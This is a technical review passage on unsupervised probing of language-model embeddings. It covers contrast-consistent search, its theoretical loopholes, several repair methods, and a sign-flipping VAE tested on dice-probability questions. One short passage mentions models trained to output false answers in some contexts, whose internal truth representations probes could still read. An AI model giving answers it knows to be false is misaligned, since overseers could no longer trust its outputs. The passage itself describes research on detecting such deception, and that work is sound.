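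Balanced datasets also helped. Burns and colleagues chose questions so that both answers were correct equally often in every dataset, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance. Normalization may be one reason. Once both groups have a mean of zero, θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) must also average zero over the training pairs. If "Yes" is correct for nine questions in ten, a probe can classify them all correctly only if this difference is, on average, nine times as large in size for the "No" questions as for the "Yes" questions. Balancing the data requires knowing the answers, so the method relied on labels indirectly.

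### Any yes/no feature satisfies the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot by itself distinguish truth from any other yes/no feature of the questions. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way at all, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

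- The consistency loss is [h + (1 − h) − 1]² = 0.
- The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The averaged answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

Neither loss can be negative, so this probe achieves the lowest possible total, and its answers depend only on the number of letters.

Their second theorem covers probes that give intermediate values. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, another probe has exactly the same loss and sorts the questions that way. For each question that the original probe puts in the wrong group, the new probe replaces both outputs with 1 minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. Their sum was 0.1 too high and is now 0.1 too low, so the consistency loss is still 0.01, but the averaged answer changes from 0.75 to 0.25.

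This theorem requires a small correction to the confidence loss. The original loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so in this example it would change from 0.09 to 0.04. Farquhar and colleagues take the minimum over both probabilities and their complements, which gives 0.04 in both cases.

They note that both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a probe of the simple form σ(θ·x + b) can express them. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimization procedure. Training might still find a probe that tracks truth, but the complement rule gives no reason to expect it.

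### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what training finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two 11-billion-parameter models, T5 and a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random seeds.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. A random half of the prompts also contained the word "Banana" and the rest contained "Shed", with the same word in both members of a pair. For Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. The principal-component method and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. The results of CCS depended on the random seed, but a substantial number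 of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

CCS can learn this even though both members of a pair contain the same word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give 1 to both and have a consistency loss of 1. To satisfy the rule, the probe has to detect a combination of word and answer, giving 1 to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and 0 to the other two. This is the probe from the first theorem, with h indicating which word the prompt contains. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that such a probe can arise when a model represents these combinations along separate directions, which other researchers have observed. Normalization does not remove the combination because it is present in half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones.

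This result did not hold for every model and dataset. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected by the added word, although some of its CCS probes still detected it. The principal-component method and k-means still found the correct answers with Chinchilla on a topic-classification dataset.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then stated at random "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Probes trained on Chinchilla accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. The same happened with T5, but its instruction-tuned version showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word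 at the end of the prompt.

In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always misclassifies texts about companies, but it didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers about companies while classifying other texts well. The principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the correct answers. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result with three other models.

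Probes trained on the correct labels worked well throughout, so the embeddings still contained the answer, but the unsupervised search had found something else. CCS and the principal-component method also agreed with each other more often than their separate accuracies would predict. Laurito and colleagues give a reason. Let a = θ·x⁺ and b = θ·x⁻. After normalization, the variance of a − b is the average of a² + b² − 2ab, which is large when a and b are far from zero and have opposite signs. Being far from zero lowers the confidence loss, and having opposite signs lowers the consistency loss. Searching only for large differences therefore also selects for much of what CCS rewards.

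### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found the further problem that a probe can obey the complement rule simply because the embeddings hardly vary along the direction it uses.

Suppose that along one direction both members of a pair have the value 0.02. The probe gives each a probability of 0.505, so the consistency loss is only 0.0001, although the probe does not distinguish the two texts. Along another direction, the values are 3.0 and −2.6. The probe gives probabilities of 0.953 and 0.069, which separate the texts clearly, but the consistency loss is higher, at about 0.0005. Training on the consistency loss alone would therefore select the first direction over the second.

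Schouten and Bloem tested this by training probes on Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, removing each loss in turn. The table shows mean percentage accuracy over 30 seeds on five datasets where ordinary CCS works well.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
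| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency loss, which encodes the complement rule, contributes much less to accuracy than the confidence loss, which was meant only to stop the probe from answering 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent this answer in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and by excluding directions along which the embeddings do not vary at all, but accuracy stayed low. They concluded that the confidence loss also pushes the probe towards directions along which the embeddings vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 to the first principal component of the embeddings, where 1 would mean the same direction. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone were nearly orthogonal to the first few components.

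High variance is a poor substitute for truth, because other features can vary more. Schouten and Bloem therefore proposed measuring consistency relative to variance. With a and b as before, one version of their method looks for the direction that minimizes:

Σ(a + b)² / Σ(a² + b²)

The sums run over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if a and b are always exact opposites and 2 if they are always equal. In the example above, the useless direction scores 2 and the useful one about 0.01, so minimizing the ratio now favours the useful one. Finding the minimum is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which has a standard exact solution, so the result does not depend on a random seed. The other version subtracts the denominator instead of dividing by it, which leaves 2Σab. Minimizing this finds the direction where the sum of the products is most negative, so it still favours large variance to some extent.

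Both versions matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable. They also did better than the principal-component method in some cases where the embedding came from the full stop after the answer. On comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, the principal-component method scored 51% to 56%, while the ratio version scored 93% to 99%. So consistency does help to find truth when researchers measure it this way.

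The calculation also yields a ranked list of directions, each with a score for how strongly the pairs contrast along it. On a dataset about plausible causes and effects, where CCS averaged 59% accuracy, two directions stood out. The first separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as guests going hungry from guests being gracious. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, but Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to recognize that it tracked truth.

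### Repairs and tests with negation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions such as "Banana" before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, first averages the two embeddings in each pair. Averaging should largely cancel the differences between true and false and between "Yes" and "No", but it keeps any feature that the two texts share. The method groups the pairs by their averages and normalizes each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has the same combination of label and word, so subtracting the group's mean removes that combination.

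With Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% when the prompts contained random words. The principal-component method improved from 51% to 81%, and a probe trained on labels reached 94%. When the prompts contained Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but the principal-component method improved only from 68% to 69%. Alice's opinion affected the original methods less than Farquhar and colleagues had found, especially with Mistral-7B.

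Cluster normalization did not help with prompt changes that affect how the model treats the question itself. Farquhar and colleagues had found that the unsupervised methods became more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it attributed those answers to a fictional professor. Laurito and colleagues found the same on another set of claims. CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor, and cluster normalization changed neither figure by more than a point. The normalization removes features unrelated to the answer, but the professor's beliefs concern the answer itself. It is unclear which prompt, if any, brings out the model's own view.

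*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tests whether CCS probes respond to the word "not". It pairs harmful claims about social groups with safe claims that contradict them, then adds "Yes" and "No" to each claim, giving four texts per pair. A consistent probe should treat agreement with the safe claim like disagreement with the harmful one. In some pairs, the two claims differ only by the word "not", and a control experiment replaces that word with the meaningless string "ttt".

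One of their measures, the Contradiction Index, multiplies the probe's outputs for agreeing with both claims, does the same for rejecting both, and adds the two products. If the outputs for agreement are 0.92 and 0.14, and those for rejection are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. Across models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by 0.32 on average between the texts with "not" and those with "ttt". Rewording the claims more freely while keeping them opposed changed the index by only 0.07. The probes therefore responded to the meaning of "not" and were less sensitive to word choice.

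This finding covers only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe claims with at least 62.5% accuracy, which Sadiekh and colleagues could determine only with labels. Harmful claims are also not necessarily false. The index cannot distinguish incoherence from uncertainty, because a probe that gave 0.5 to all four texts would be coherent and still score 0.5. Sadiekh and colleagues caution that the probe's outputs are not classical probabilities, since the outputs for contradictory claims need not sum to 1.

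### One axiom as a search criterion

The complement rule excludes very little. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues implies that 100 questions allow 2¹⁰⁰ sets of yes/no answers, all of which satisfy the rule perfectly. When CCS found the correct set, it did so mostly because of other design choices. The contrast pairs made truth one of the main differences between the texts, the confidence loss favoured prominent features, and the researchers balanced the questions and chose the sign with the help of labels.

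Comparing statements with their negations can be enough to find truth when truth is the most prominent contrast. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose studied models trained to give false answers in certain contexts (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2023). Probes fitted to the middle layers in truthful contexts, including probes trained without labels, still worked well in the untruthful ones. This suggests that a model can represent the truth even while it outputs something else, and that a probe can find it if truth stands out in the training examples.

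Adding more rules might exclude features like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more rules would isolate a model's own beliefs. Language models predict text by people with many different views, so they probably represent what those people believe. If a person's beliefs are consistent, they satisfy the same rules as the model's own beliefs. Burns has suggested that only a few sets of beliefs would fit the rules and that researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including those of political groups, cultures and famous people.

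Zhu and colleagues face the same difficulty because they impose the complement rule through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses embeddings into a few variables. If the recovered probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one, this shows only that the constraint worked. Evidence that the probabilities concern the event has to come from their accuracy.

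## A variational autoencoder in which flipping one variable negates the event

Zhu and colleagues train a network to compress each question's embedding into ten numbers and rebuild the embedding from them. They also train it so that changing the sign of the first number, while keeping the other nine fixed, turns the code for "a 5" into a code for "not a 5". An event's log-odds also change sign when the event is negated, so the researchers treat the first number as the log-odds and convert it into a probability.

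Their paper first appeared in May 2025. Princeton University (2026) lists it among the posters at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in Rio de Janeiro, and the university's *Publications* page places it in volume 48 of the society's proceedings.

### How an ordinary VAE works

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes for each input instead of a single code.

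Let e be the embedding of a question. For each of the ten latent variables that make up the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The program then draws a value:

z = μ + sε

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because all the randomness is in ε, the training algorithm can still calculate how a small change in μ or s would affect the result. The decoder turns the ten values into a prediction of e.

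A VAE treats the data as the product of a two-stage random process. First, each latent variable takes a value from a standard normal distribution, which is the prior p(z). Then those values give rise to an embedding with probability p(e|z), which the decoder computes. Training should make the actual embeddings as probable as possible, but calculating log p(e) exactly would require averaging over every possible code. Kingma and Welling therefore maximize a lower bound on it:

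log p(e) ≥ E[log p(e|z)] − D(q(z|e) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|e) is the distribution of codes that the encoder outputs for e, and E is an average over codes drawn from it.

The first term measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given a code for e, assigns a high probability to e. If the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, raising this term means reducing the squared distance between e and the rebuilt embedding.

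The second term, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when they match. For normal distributions, Kingma and Welling give a formula, summed over the latent variables:

D = ½ Σ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A variable with μ = 0 and s = 1 contributes nothing to the divergence, but it carries no information about e. A variable with μ = −1.6 and s = 0.5 contributes about 1.60. Changing μ to +1.6 leaves this contribution the same, because the divergence depends on the mean only through its square.

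The two terms conflict because good reconstruction needs codes that differ from one embedding to the next, while the divergence term pulls every code toward the same distribution. Zhu and colleagues multiply the divergence by a weight β, which they set to 5, compared with 1 in an ordinary VAE. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) describes β as regulating how much information about the input the latent variables preserve. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) notes that higher values often make reconstructions less faithful, but also encourage the variables to separate different features of the data.

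Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain both effects by splitting the divergence, averaged over the dataset, into two parts:

average D = I(e; z) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The mutual information, I(e; z), is how much information a code contains about the embedding it came from. The other part measures how far q(z), the distribution of codes pooled across the dataset, is from the prior. The ten variables are independent in the prior, so pushing q(z) toward the prior encourages each variable to hold a separate feature. But a larger β also penalizes the mutual information more, which leaves the decoder with less information about the embedding.

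### Predicting the complement's embedding

Ordinary VAE training does not push the model to store an event's probability in any particular variable, or to store it at all unless doing so helps rebuild the embedding. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second training step to make flipping one variable negate the event.

They write ¬e for the embedding of the question about the complement. Despite the symbol, ¬e is not e with its signs reversed. It is the vector that the language model computes when it reads the other question. The complement step works as follows:

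1. The encoder turns e into ten means and standard deviations, and the program draws a code z = (z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀).
2. The program changes the sign of the first variable only, which gives z̃ = (−z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀).
3. The decoder, which is the same one that rebuilds e from z, turns z̃ into a prediction of ¬e.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to ¬e, while the divergence term keeps the codes near the prior.

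Two questions about complementary events share most of their content, such as the number of dice and the number of sides. The nine unchanged variables can encode this shared content. Any difference between the two predicted embeddings must come from the sign of z₁, the only part of the code that changes.

The objective for this step starts from a lower bound on the log probability of the complement's embedding given the event's:

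log p(¬e|e) ≥ E[log p(¬e|z, e)] − D(q(z|e) ‖ p(z|e))

Two approximations turn this bound into something the network can calculate:

- **The decoder receives only the altered code.** The term p(¬e|z̃) replaces p(¬e|z, e), which assumes that ten numbers retain everything in e that helps to predict ¬e.
- **The prior stands in for the true distribution of codes.** The term p(z) replaces p(z|e), the distribution of codes that could have produced e. That distribution is intractable and differs between questions, while the prior is the same for all of them.

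With the weight β, the quantity to maximize is:

E[log p(¬e|z̃)] − β D(q(z|e) ‖ p(z))

Withholding e from the decoder is convenient and also useful, because the two questions are so similar that a decoder with access to e could copy most of it and make little use of the code. However, replacing p(z|e) with the prior penalizes the encoder whenever its codes carry information, whereas the original bound would not penalize an encoder that matched p(z|e) exactly.

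### Training and reading out a probability

In the 2025 version, Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-9b-instruct, an open-weight model from Google, and trained the VAE on 1,728 questions about dice and the complement of each. These were their settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Input | Embedding at the prompt's last token, final layer |
| Latent variables | 10, of which the complement step flips the first |
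| Encoder and decoder | Three-layer feedforward networks, with each layer as wide as the embedding |
| Activation function | GELU |
| Weight on the divergence (β) | 5 |
| Batch | 128 randomly chosen embeddings, with those of their complements |
| Schedule | Reconstruction and complement steps interleaved every 10 batches |
| Optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.0001 |

Training uses neither the true probabilities nor the probabilities that the language model states. However, someone must specify which questions are complements, just as CCS requires contrast pairs.

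To recover a probability after training, one passes a question's embedding through the encoder and takes the mean of the first variable. The decoder has no further role. The mean can be any positive or negative number, so it cannot itself be a probability, but it can be a log-odds value. The sigmoid function from CCS, also called the logistic function, converts it:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z₁))

Zhu and colleagues also rescale the variable at this point with a constant called the temperature, which they set to 5.

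Log-odds and the probability minus one half both change sign under negation. The latter is −1/3 for rolling a 5 and +1/3 for rolling anything else. Neither training objective contains the logistic function, so training gives no specific reason for z₁ to hold log-odds rather than another quantity with this symmetry. Interpreting z₁ as log-odds is an assumption made only after training. The objectives also do not determine which sign of z₁ means "likely", an ambiguity that CCS shares.

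### One pair, three numbers

Suppose the encoder maps the question about rolling a 5 to −1.6 and, in a separate pass, maps the question about rolling anything else to +1.4. Both values are log-odds, with any rescaling already applied.

| Source of the number | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The event, encoded | −1.6 | 0.168 |
| The event's code with the sign changed | +1.6 | 0.832 |
| The complement, encoded separately | +1.4 | 0.802 |

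The first two probabilities sum to exactly 1, as they would for any value of z₁:

1/(1 + exp(−z₁)) + 1/(1 + exp(z₁)) = 1

This follows from the logistic function alone. It would also hold for an untrained encoder with random weights, because the two rows contain the same measurement with opposite signs. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about the language model.

The first and third rows give the recovered probabilities of the two questions. They sum to 0.970, so the incoherence score is |0.168 + 0.802 − 1| = 0.030. Here the encoder processed two different embeddings, and the arithmetic did not require their codes to be near mirror images. Zhu and colleagues calculate their incoherence scores from separately encoded questions, so low scores are an empirical result.

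The result reflects the encoder as well as the language model, because the complement step trained the encoder to produce this symmetry. Low incoherence on the training questions shows that the training worked. Low incoherence on new questions is better evidence about the language model, because the encoder must find the same relation between embeddings it has not seen.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the codes of events with those of their complements, and found a negative relationship only in the first variable. A negative relationship does not guarantee coherence. If every complement encoded to −z₁ + 0.5, the correlation would be −1, but the event at −1.6 would have a complement at +2.1, and their probabilities, 0.168 and 0.891, would sum to 1.059 rather than 1.

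### What the zero-mean prior does

Zhu and colleagues argue that the prior effectively enforces the complement rule. The log-odds of an event and its complement sum to zero, and the prior has a mean of zero, so they interpret the pull toward the prior as a pull toward the rule. They add that a larger β enforces the rule more strongly.

This argument is mistaken because the average over a dataset is different from the sum within a pair. For example, two encoders could produce the same four values for two events and their complements, with the same standard deviations, but assign the values to different questions.

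| | Event 1 | Complement 1 | Event 2 | Complement 2 | Incoherence of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | −1.6 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Encoder B | −1.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.6 | 0.431 |

Both sets of values have a mean of zero. Their squared means add up to the same total, so the divergence penalty is the same. But encoder A is perfectly coherent, while encoder B is not. Encoder B gives probabilities of 0.168 and 0.401 to the first event and its complement, and 0.599 and 0.832 to the second event and its complement.

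Kim and Mnih split the penalty into two parts. One depends on the pool of codes, and the other depends on how well a code identifies its embedding. Both are the same for the two encoders, so the penalty is the same too, and neither part depends on which embeddings belong together.

The prior does affect the pool. By a standard inequality, which *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) applies to VAE codes, the divergence from the prior limits how far the share of pooled codes in any region can differ from the prior's share. Half of a standard normal distribution lies above zero, so if the divergence is small, about half of all the first variables must be positive. Both encoders in the table meet that condition.

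The zero mean also makes z and z̃ equally probable under the prior, so flipping the first variable never makes a code less likely. If the prior had a mean of 1, −1.6 would be much farther from the center than +1.6, and the divergence term would favor one member of each pair. A prior centered on zero is compatible with the complement rule but is not enough to enforce it.

Raising β can also lower the incoherence score by pulling the means toward zero, because codes near zero become probabilities near 0.5. If the two codes in the worked example shrank to a tenth of their size, −0.16 and +0.14, the probabilities would be 0.460 and 0.535. The incoherence score would fall from 0.030 to 0.005, but a one-in-six event would have a probability of 0.46. Kim and Mnih point out that, in the limit, codes can match the prior exactly and carry no information about the data. Every recovered probability would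 then be 0.5, so every pair would be perfectly coherent.

The complement step links the two members of a pair. If training also includes rebuilding ¬e from its own code, the decoder has to produce ¬e from two codes, the one the encoder gives ¬e and the altered code z̃ made from e. If the decoder turns noticeably different codes into noticeably different embeddings, it can meet both requirements only when the two codes are close. The first variable in the code for ¬e must then be close to −z₁, and the other nine must be close to those in the code for e.

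Changing the sign of one variable leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, so the complement step's approximate objective is in fact a lower bound on log p(¬e). The reconstruction objective is a lower bound on the same quantity when ¬e is the input. For a given decoder, both steps therefore reward the same codes for ¬e, although the reconstruction step computes them from ¬e and the complement step computes them from e.

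The two codes are only loosely tied, because neither objective includes a term that compares them directly, the way the consistency loss in CCS compares two probabilities. If the decoder produces almost the same embedding from +1.4 as from +1.6, training does little to close the gap between those values. Zhu and colleagues could have imposed the complement rule explicitly by penalizing the squared sum of the two codes' first variables. But low incoherence would then have been a weaker finding, because the model would have been trained to produce it.

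### A harder task than CCS, with a similar loophole

CCS only assigns a number to each text, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can minimize its loss. The VAE must predict every component of the complement's embedding from ten numbers, so a code that recorded only whether a question has an even number of letters would do badly. The nine variables that stay the same can encode irrelevant content that both questions share, such as the word "Banana" in the experiments on CCS.

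The VAE also has no counterpart to CCS's confidence loss, which pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1. It is better suited to chance events because a probability of 1/6 isn't penalized just for being far from certainty. The VAE's divergence term pulls probabilities toward 0.5 instead. How far the first variable spreads from zero depends on the balance between this term and the reconstruction term, and neither measures whether the resulting probabilities match how often events occur.

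Predicting the whole embedding is also easier than it sounds, because the embeddings of an event and its complement point in almost the same direction in Gemma's final layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. A decoder that ignored the sign of z₁ and reconstructed e would already predict ¬e quite well. The sign change has to account only for the small remaining difference, which may not be related to probability.

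The complement of rolling "greater than 3", for example, is rolling "at most 3", so negating the event also reverses the wording. If z₁ were +1 for "greater than" and −1 for "at most", flipping its sign would correctly indicate the other wording, and the logistic function would give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, which sum to 1. But "greater than 1" and "greater than 5" would both get 0.731, although their true probabilities on a six-sided die are 5/6 and 1/6.

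The reversing feature need not be consistent from one pair to the next. Suppose the nine shared variables identify the pair, and a coin toss decides which member gets z₁ = +1 and which gets −1. A flexible enough decoder could learn to reproduce both embeddings of every pair from these codes. This is the counterpart of the first theorem about CCS, and like that theorem it does not show that training finds such a solution. An encoder would have difficulty extending arbitrary assignments to new questions, and β limits how much the shared variables can store. Both favor simple features that reverse in a regular way, which include wording as well as probability.

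When an event is about as likely as not, the complement step even favors storing the question's wording in z₁ rather than the log-odds. On a six-sided die, "greater than 3" and "at most 3" both have probability 1/2, so their log-odds are both 0. If z₁ held the log-odds, flipping its sign would change nothing, and because the nine shared variables also stay the same, the decoder would have to predict the same embedding for both questions. It could predict a different embedding for each if z₁ recorded the wording instead.

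Normalization partly protects CCS against features of this kind, but the VAE's two objectives include no such correction. If "not" shifts every embedding in roughly the same direction, the first variable can encode that shift.

For questions about a single face of a die, a variable that tracked only the wording could look accurate. For any face, such as 5, the probability of "a 5" is 1/6 and the probability of "not a 5" is 5/6, so an encoder that gave a low number to "a" and a high number to "not a" would rank all these events correctly without representing how likely any of them was. Questions with thresholds are more informative, because the probability of rolling "greater than" a given number falls as that number rises, while the rest of the wording stays the same.

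## What the dice experiments found

Zhu and colleagues used questions about dice to test whether the first variable holds a probability or just some feature of the wording that reverses under negation. If it holds a probability, the recovered numbers should match the true probabilities.

### The questions

The training questions cover 30 combinations of dice: one to five dice with 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 sides, one to three with 10 sides, and one or two with 17 sides. Some questions ask for the probability of an exact number or total, and others ask whether the result is above or below a given number. There are 1,728 questions, an average of four for each of the 432 possible results, and each is paired with a question about the complementary event.

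The 480 test questions are also paired with their complements and use four dice combinations not included in training: six 6-sided dice, four 10-sided, three 12-sided and two 16-sided. For example, two 16-sided dice total more than 17 with probability 15/32, or 0.469, and at most 17 with probability 17/32, or 0.531. They total exactly 17 with probability 1/16.

These questions give every number needed for the answer. *Latent Coherence* found that strong 2026 models solve fully specified calculations almost exactly. Gemma-2-9b-instruct is much smaller, though, and Zhu and colleagues asked it only for "an intuitive probability judgment" between 0 and 1. They ran it at temperature 1, so each written answer was a random draw.

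### More coherent but no more accurate

The table gives the results for the test dice. "Normalized" means that Zhu and colleagues divided each of the two written answers in a pair by their sum. The squared error is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true probability.

| Estimate | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | 0.137 | 0.729 | 0.093 |
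| Judged, normalized | 0.002 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| Recovered | 0.038 | 0.733 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip step | 0.346 | 0.717 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | −0.133 | 0.465 |

Recovery removed almost three-quarters of the incoherence on dice that the encoder had never seen, but it did not make the probabilities more accurate. Their squared error was slightly higher than that of the written answers, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and their correlation with the truth was practically the same.

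On the training dice, the recovered probabilities had an incoherence of 0.023 and a squared error of 0.059, close to the 0.060 for Gemma's written answers. Both squared errors were much higher on the test dice. Gemma's written answers involve no training on either set, so the increase in their error suggests that the test dice are harder. Overfitting by the VAE may therefore not explain all of the increase in error for the recovered probabilities.

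Normalizing the answers by simple division gave the same squared error as the recovered probabilities, and less incoherence. The remaining incoherence, 0.0021, is what one pair with a score of 1 would produce (1/480). Gemma presumably answered 0 to both questions in that pair, which would make normalization impossible.

Zhu and colleagues describe the normalized and recovered probabilities as statistically indistinguishable in coherence, citing t = 1.01. Their 95% confidence intervals contradict this, running from −0.002 to 0.006 for the normalized probabilities and from 0.031 to 0.045 for the recovered ones. Testing the normalized scores against zero would give a t of about 1, so the reported comparison is probably a mistake.

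Recovery has one advantage over division, which needs the answers to both questions. The encoder processes each embedding separately, so it can give a nearly coherent probability for an event without using the question about the event's complement.

For the row without the sign-flip step, Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on the same embeddings. None of its ten variables clearly reversed between events and complements, so they used the one with the most negative correlation, only −0.31. Its probabilities were far less coherent than Gemma's written answers, but their correlation with the truth was 0.717, against 0.733 with the sign-flip step. The complement rule therefore improved coherence a great deal but accuracy only a little. Plain compression tracked the odds about as well, much as principal components did nearly as well as contrast-consistent search.

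### Does writing the answer lose information?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that critical information might be lost when a model states a probability in text, and that the ability to give more accurate judgments stays hidden in the embeddings. The test results do not support the claim about accuracy, so the argument that information is lost must depend on coherence, or on the recovered probabilities containing something the written answers lack.

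Gemma's written answers and the recovered probabilities have a correlation of 0.90. If they were related only through the true probabilities, their correlation would be about 0.53, the product of their separate correlations with the truth (0.729 and 0.733). The two therefore share errors, and their correlation is still about 0.79 after controlling for the true probabilities. When Gemma's written answer is too high for an event's true probability, the recovered probability usually is too.

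One explanation is that the encoder mostly recovers the answer Gemma is about to write. The embedding is the vector from which the model computes the first token of its reply, and it can contain information about more than that token. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue. They trained probes on its last-token vectors from the last eight layers to predict the number it would write next. The probes identified that number's order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time, before the model had written a digit.

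For series between −1 and 1, the probes predicted the mean of 100 sampled continuations with a squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. Their error was higher, at 0.015, when predicting the number the model would write if it always chose the most likely token. They also predicted how widely the sampled numbers would spread. Piskorz and colleagues trained the probes on the model's own outputs, so the probes predict what the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

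If Gemma's embeddings likewise encode a range of possible answers, a number read from the middle of that range would contain no sampling noise, so it would be more coherent than a single random draw even if the model had no separate, better judgment. A fairer comparison would average several written answers to each question. Li and colleagues estimate how much incoherence random variation alone would cause in their models, but Zhu and colleagues do not, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's 0.137 would remain after averaging.

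The most accurate probabilities for the test dice came from Gemma's text answers. In an additional experiment, Zhu and colleagues put both events into one prompt, allowed Gemma to reason before answering, and asked for the two probabilities together. Incoherence was practically zero, the correlation with the truth rose to 0.81, and the squared error fell to 0.07. These answers were significantly better than Gemma's separate intuitive answers. Gemma could make the two probabilities coherent by subtracting one from 1 to get the other, but that alone does not explain why they became more accurate. Because the experiment introduced reasoning and the joint prompt together, it does not separate their effects.

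This result is compatible with the claim about lost information, because a model could lose information when it answers quickly and still do better when it works the problem out. The embedding at the end of the prompt is computed before any reasoning, so it cannot contain the results of later steps. Still, asking Gemma to reason gives better probabilities than reading the embedding. Applying the VAE to an embedding taken after the reasoning would show whether recovery adds anything at that point.

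### Llama, where the two sets of numbers differ more

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on the training dice only. Its written answers were worse than Gemma's, with an incoherence of 0.24. Recovery reduced this to 0.07.

| Model, training dice | Correlation of judged with truth | Correlation of recovered with truth | Correlation of judged with recovered | Squared error, judged | Squared error, recovered |
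|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.803 | 0.826 | 0.910 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Llama | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.562 | 0.097 | 0.113 |

Llama's squared error rose, though Zhu and colleagues describe it only as "not improved". Their test statistic (t = −3.94 over 3,456 questions) makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rise. From the results for two models, they infer that recovery produces accurate probabilities only when the model is good at judging them. The results fit that idea, but two models are too few to establish it.

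Llama gives better evidence than Gemma that embeddings contain information missing from the written answers. Its judged and recovered probabilities are about equally accurate but agree much less with each other, so they make partly different errors. The three correlations imply that the best weighted average of the two would correlate with the truth at about 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the judged probabilities alone. The same calculation for Gemma on these dice gives 0.84, barely above the 0.83 for the recovered probabilities alone.

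Some of Llama's gain could again come from cancelling sampling noise. Averaging two written answers to each question might help as much as averaging one written answer with one recovered probability. If it helped less, the embedding would contain information about the odds that is missing from repeated answers.

### What the other variables hold

If the first variable holds the probability, the other nine should hold the remaining information about the question. Zhu and colleagues described each question by six features: the number of rolls, the number of sides, the outcome asked about, the true probability, whether the question concerns a sum, and the type of comparison. They then tried to predict each feature from the ten variables using lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero.

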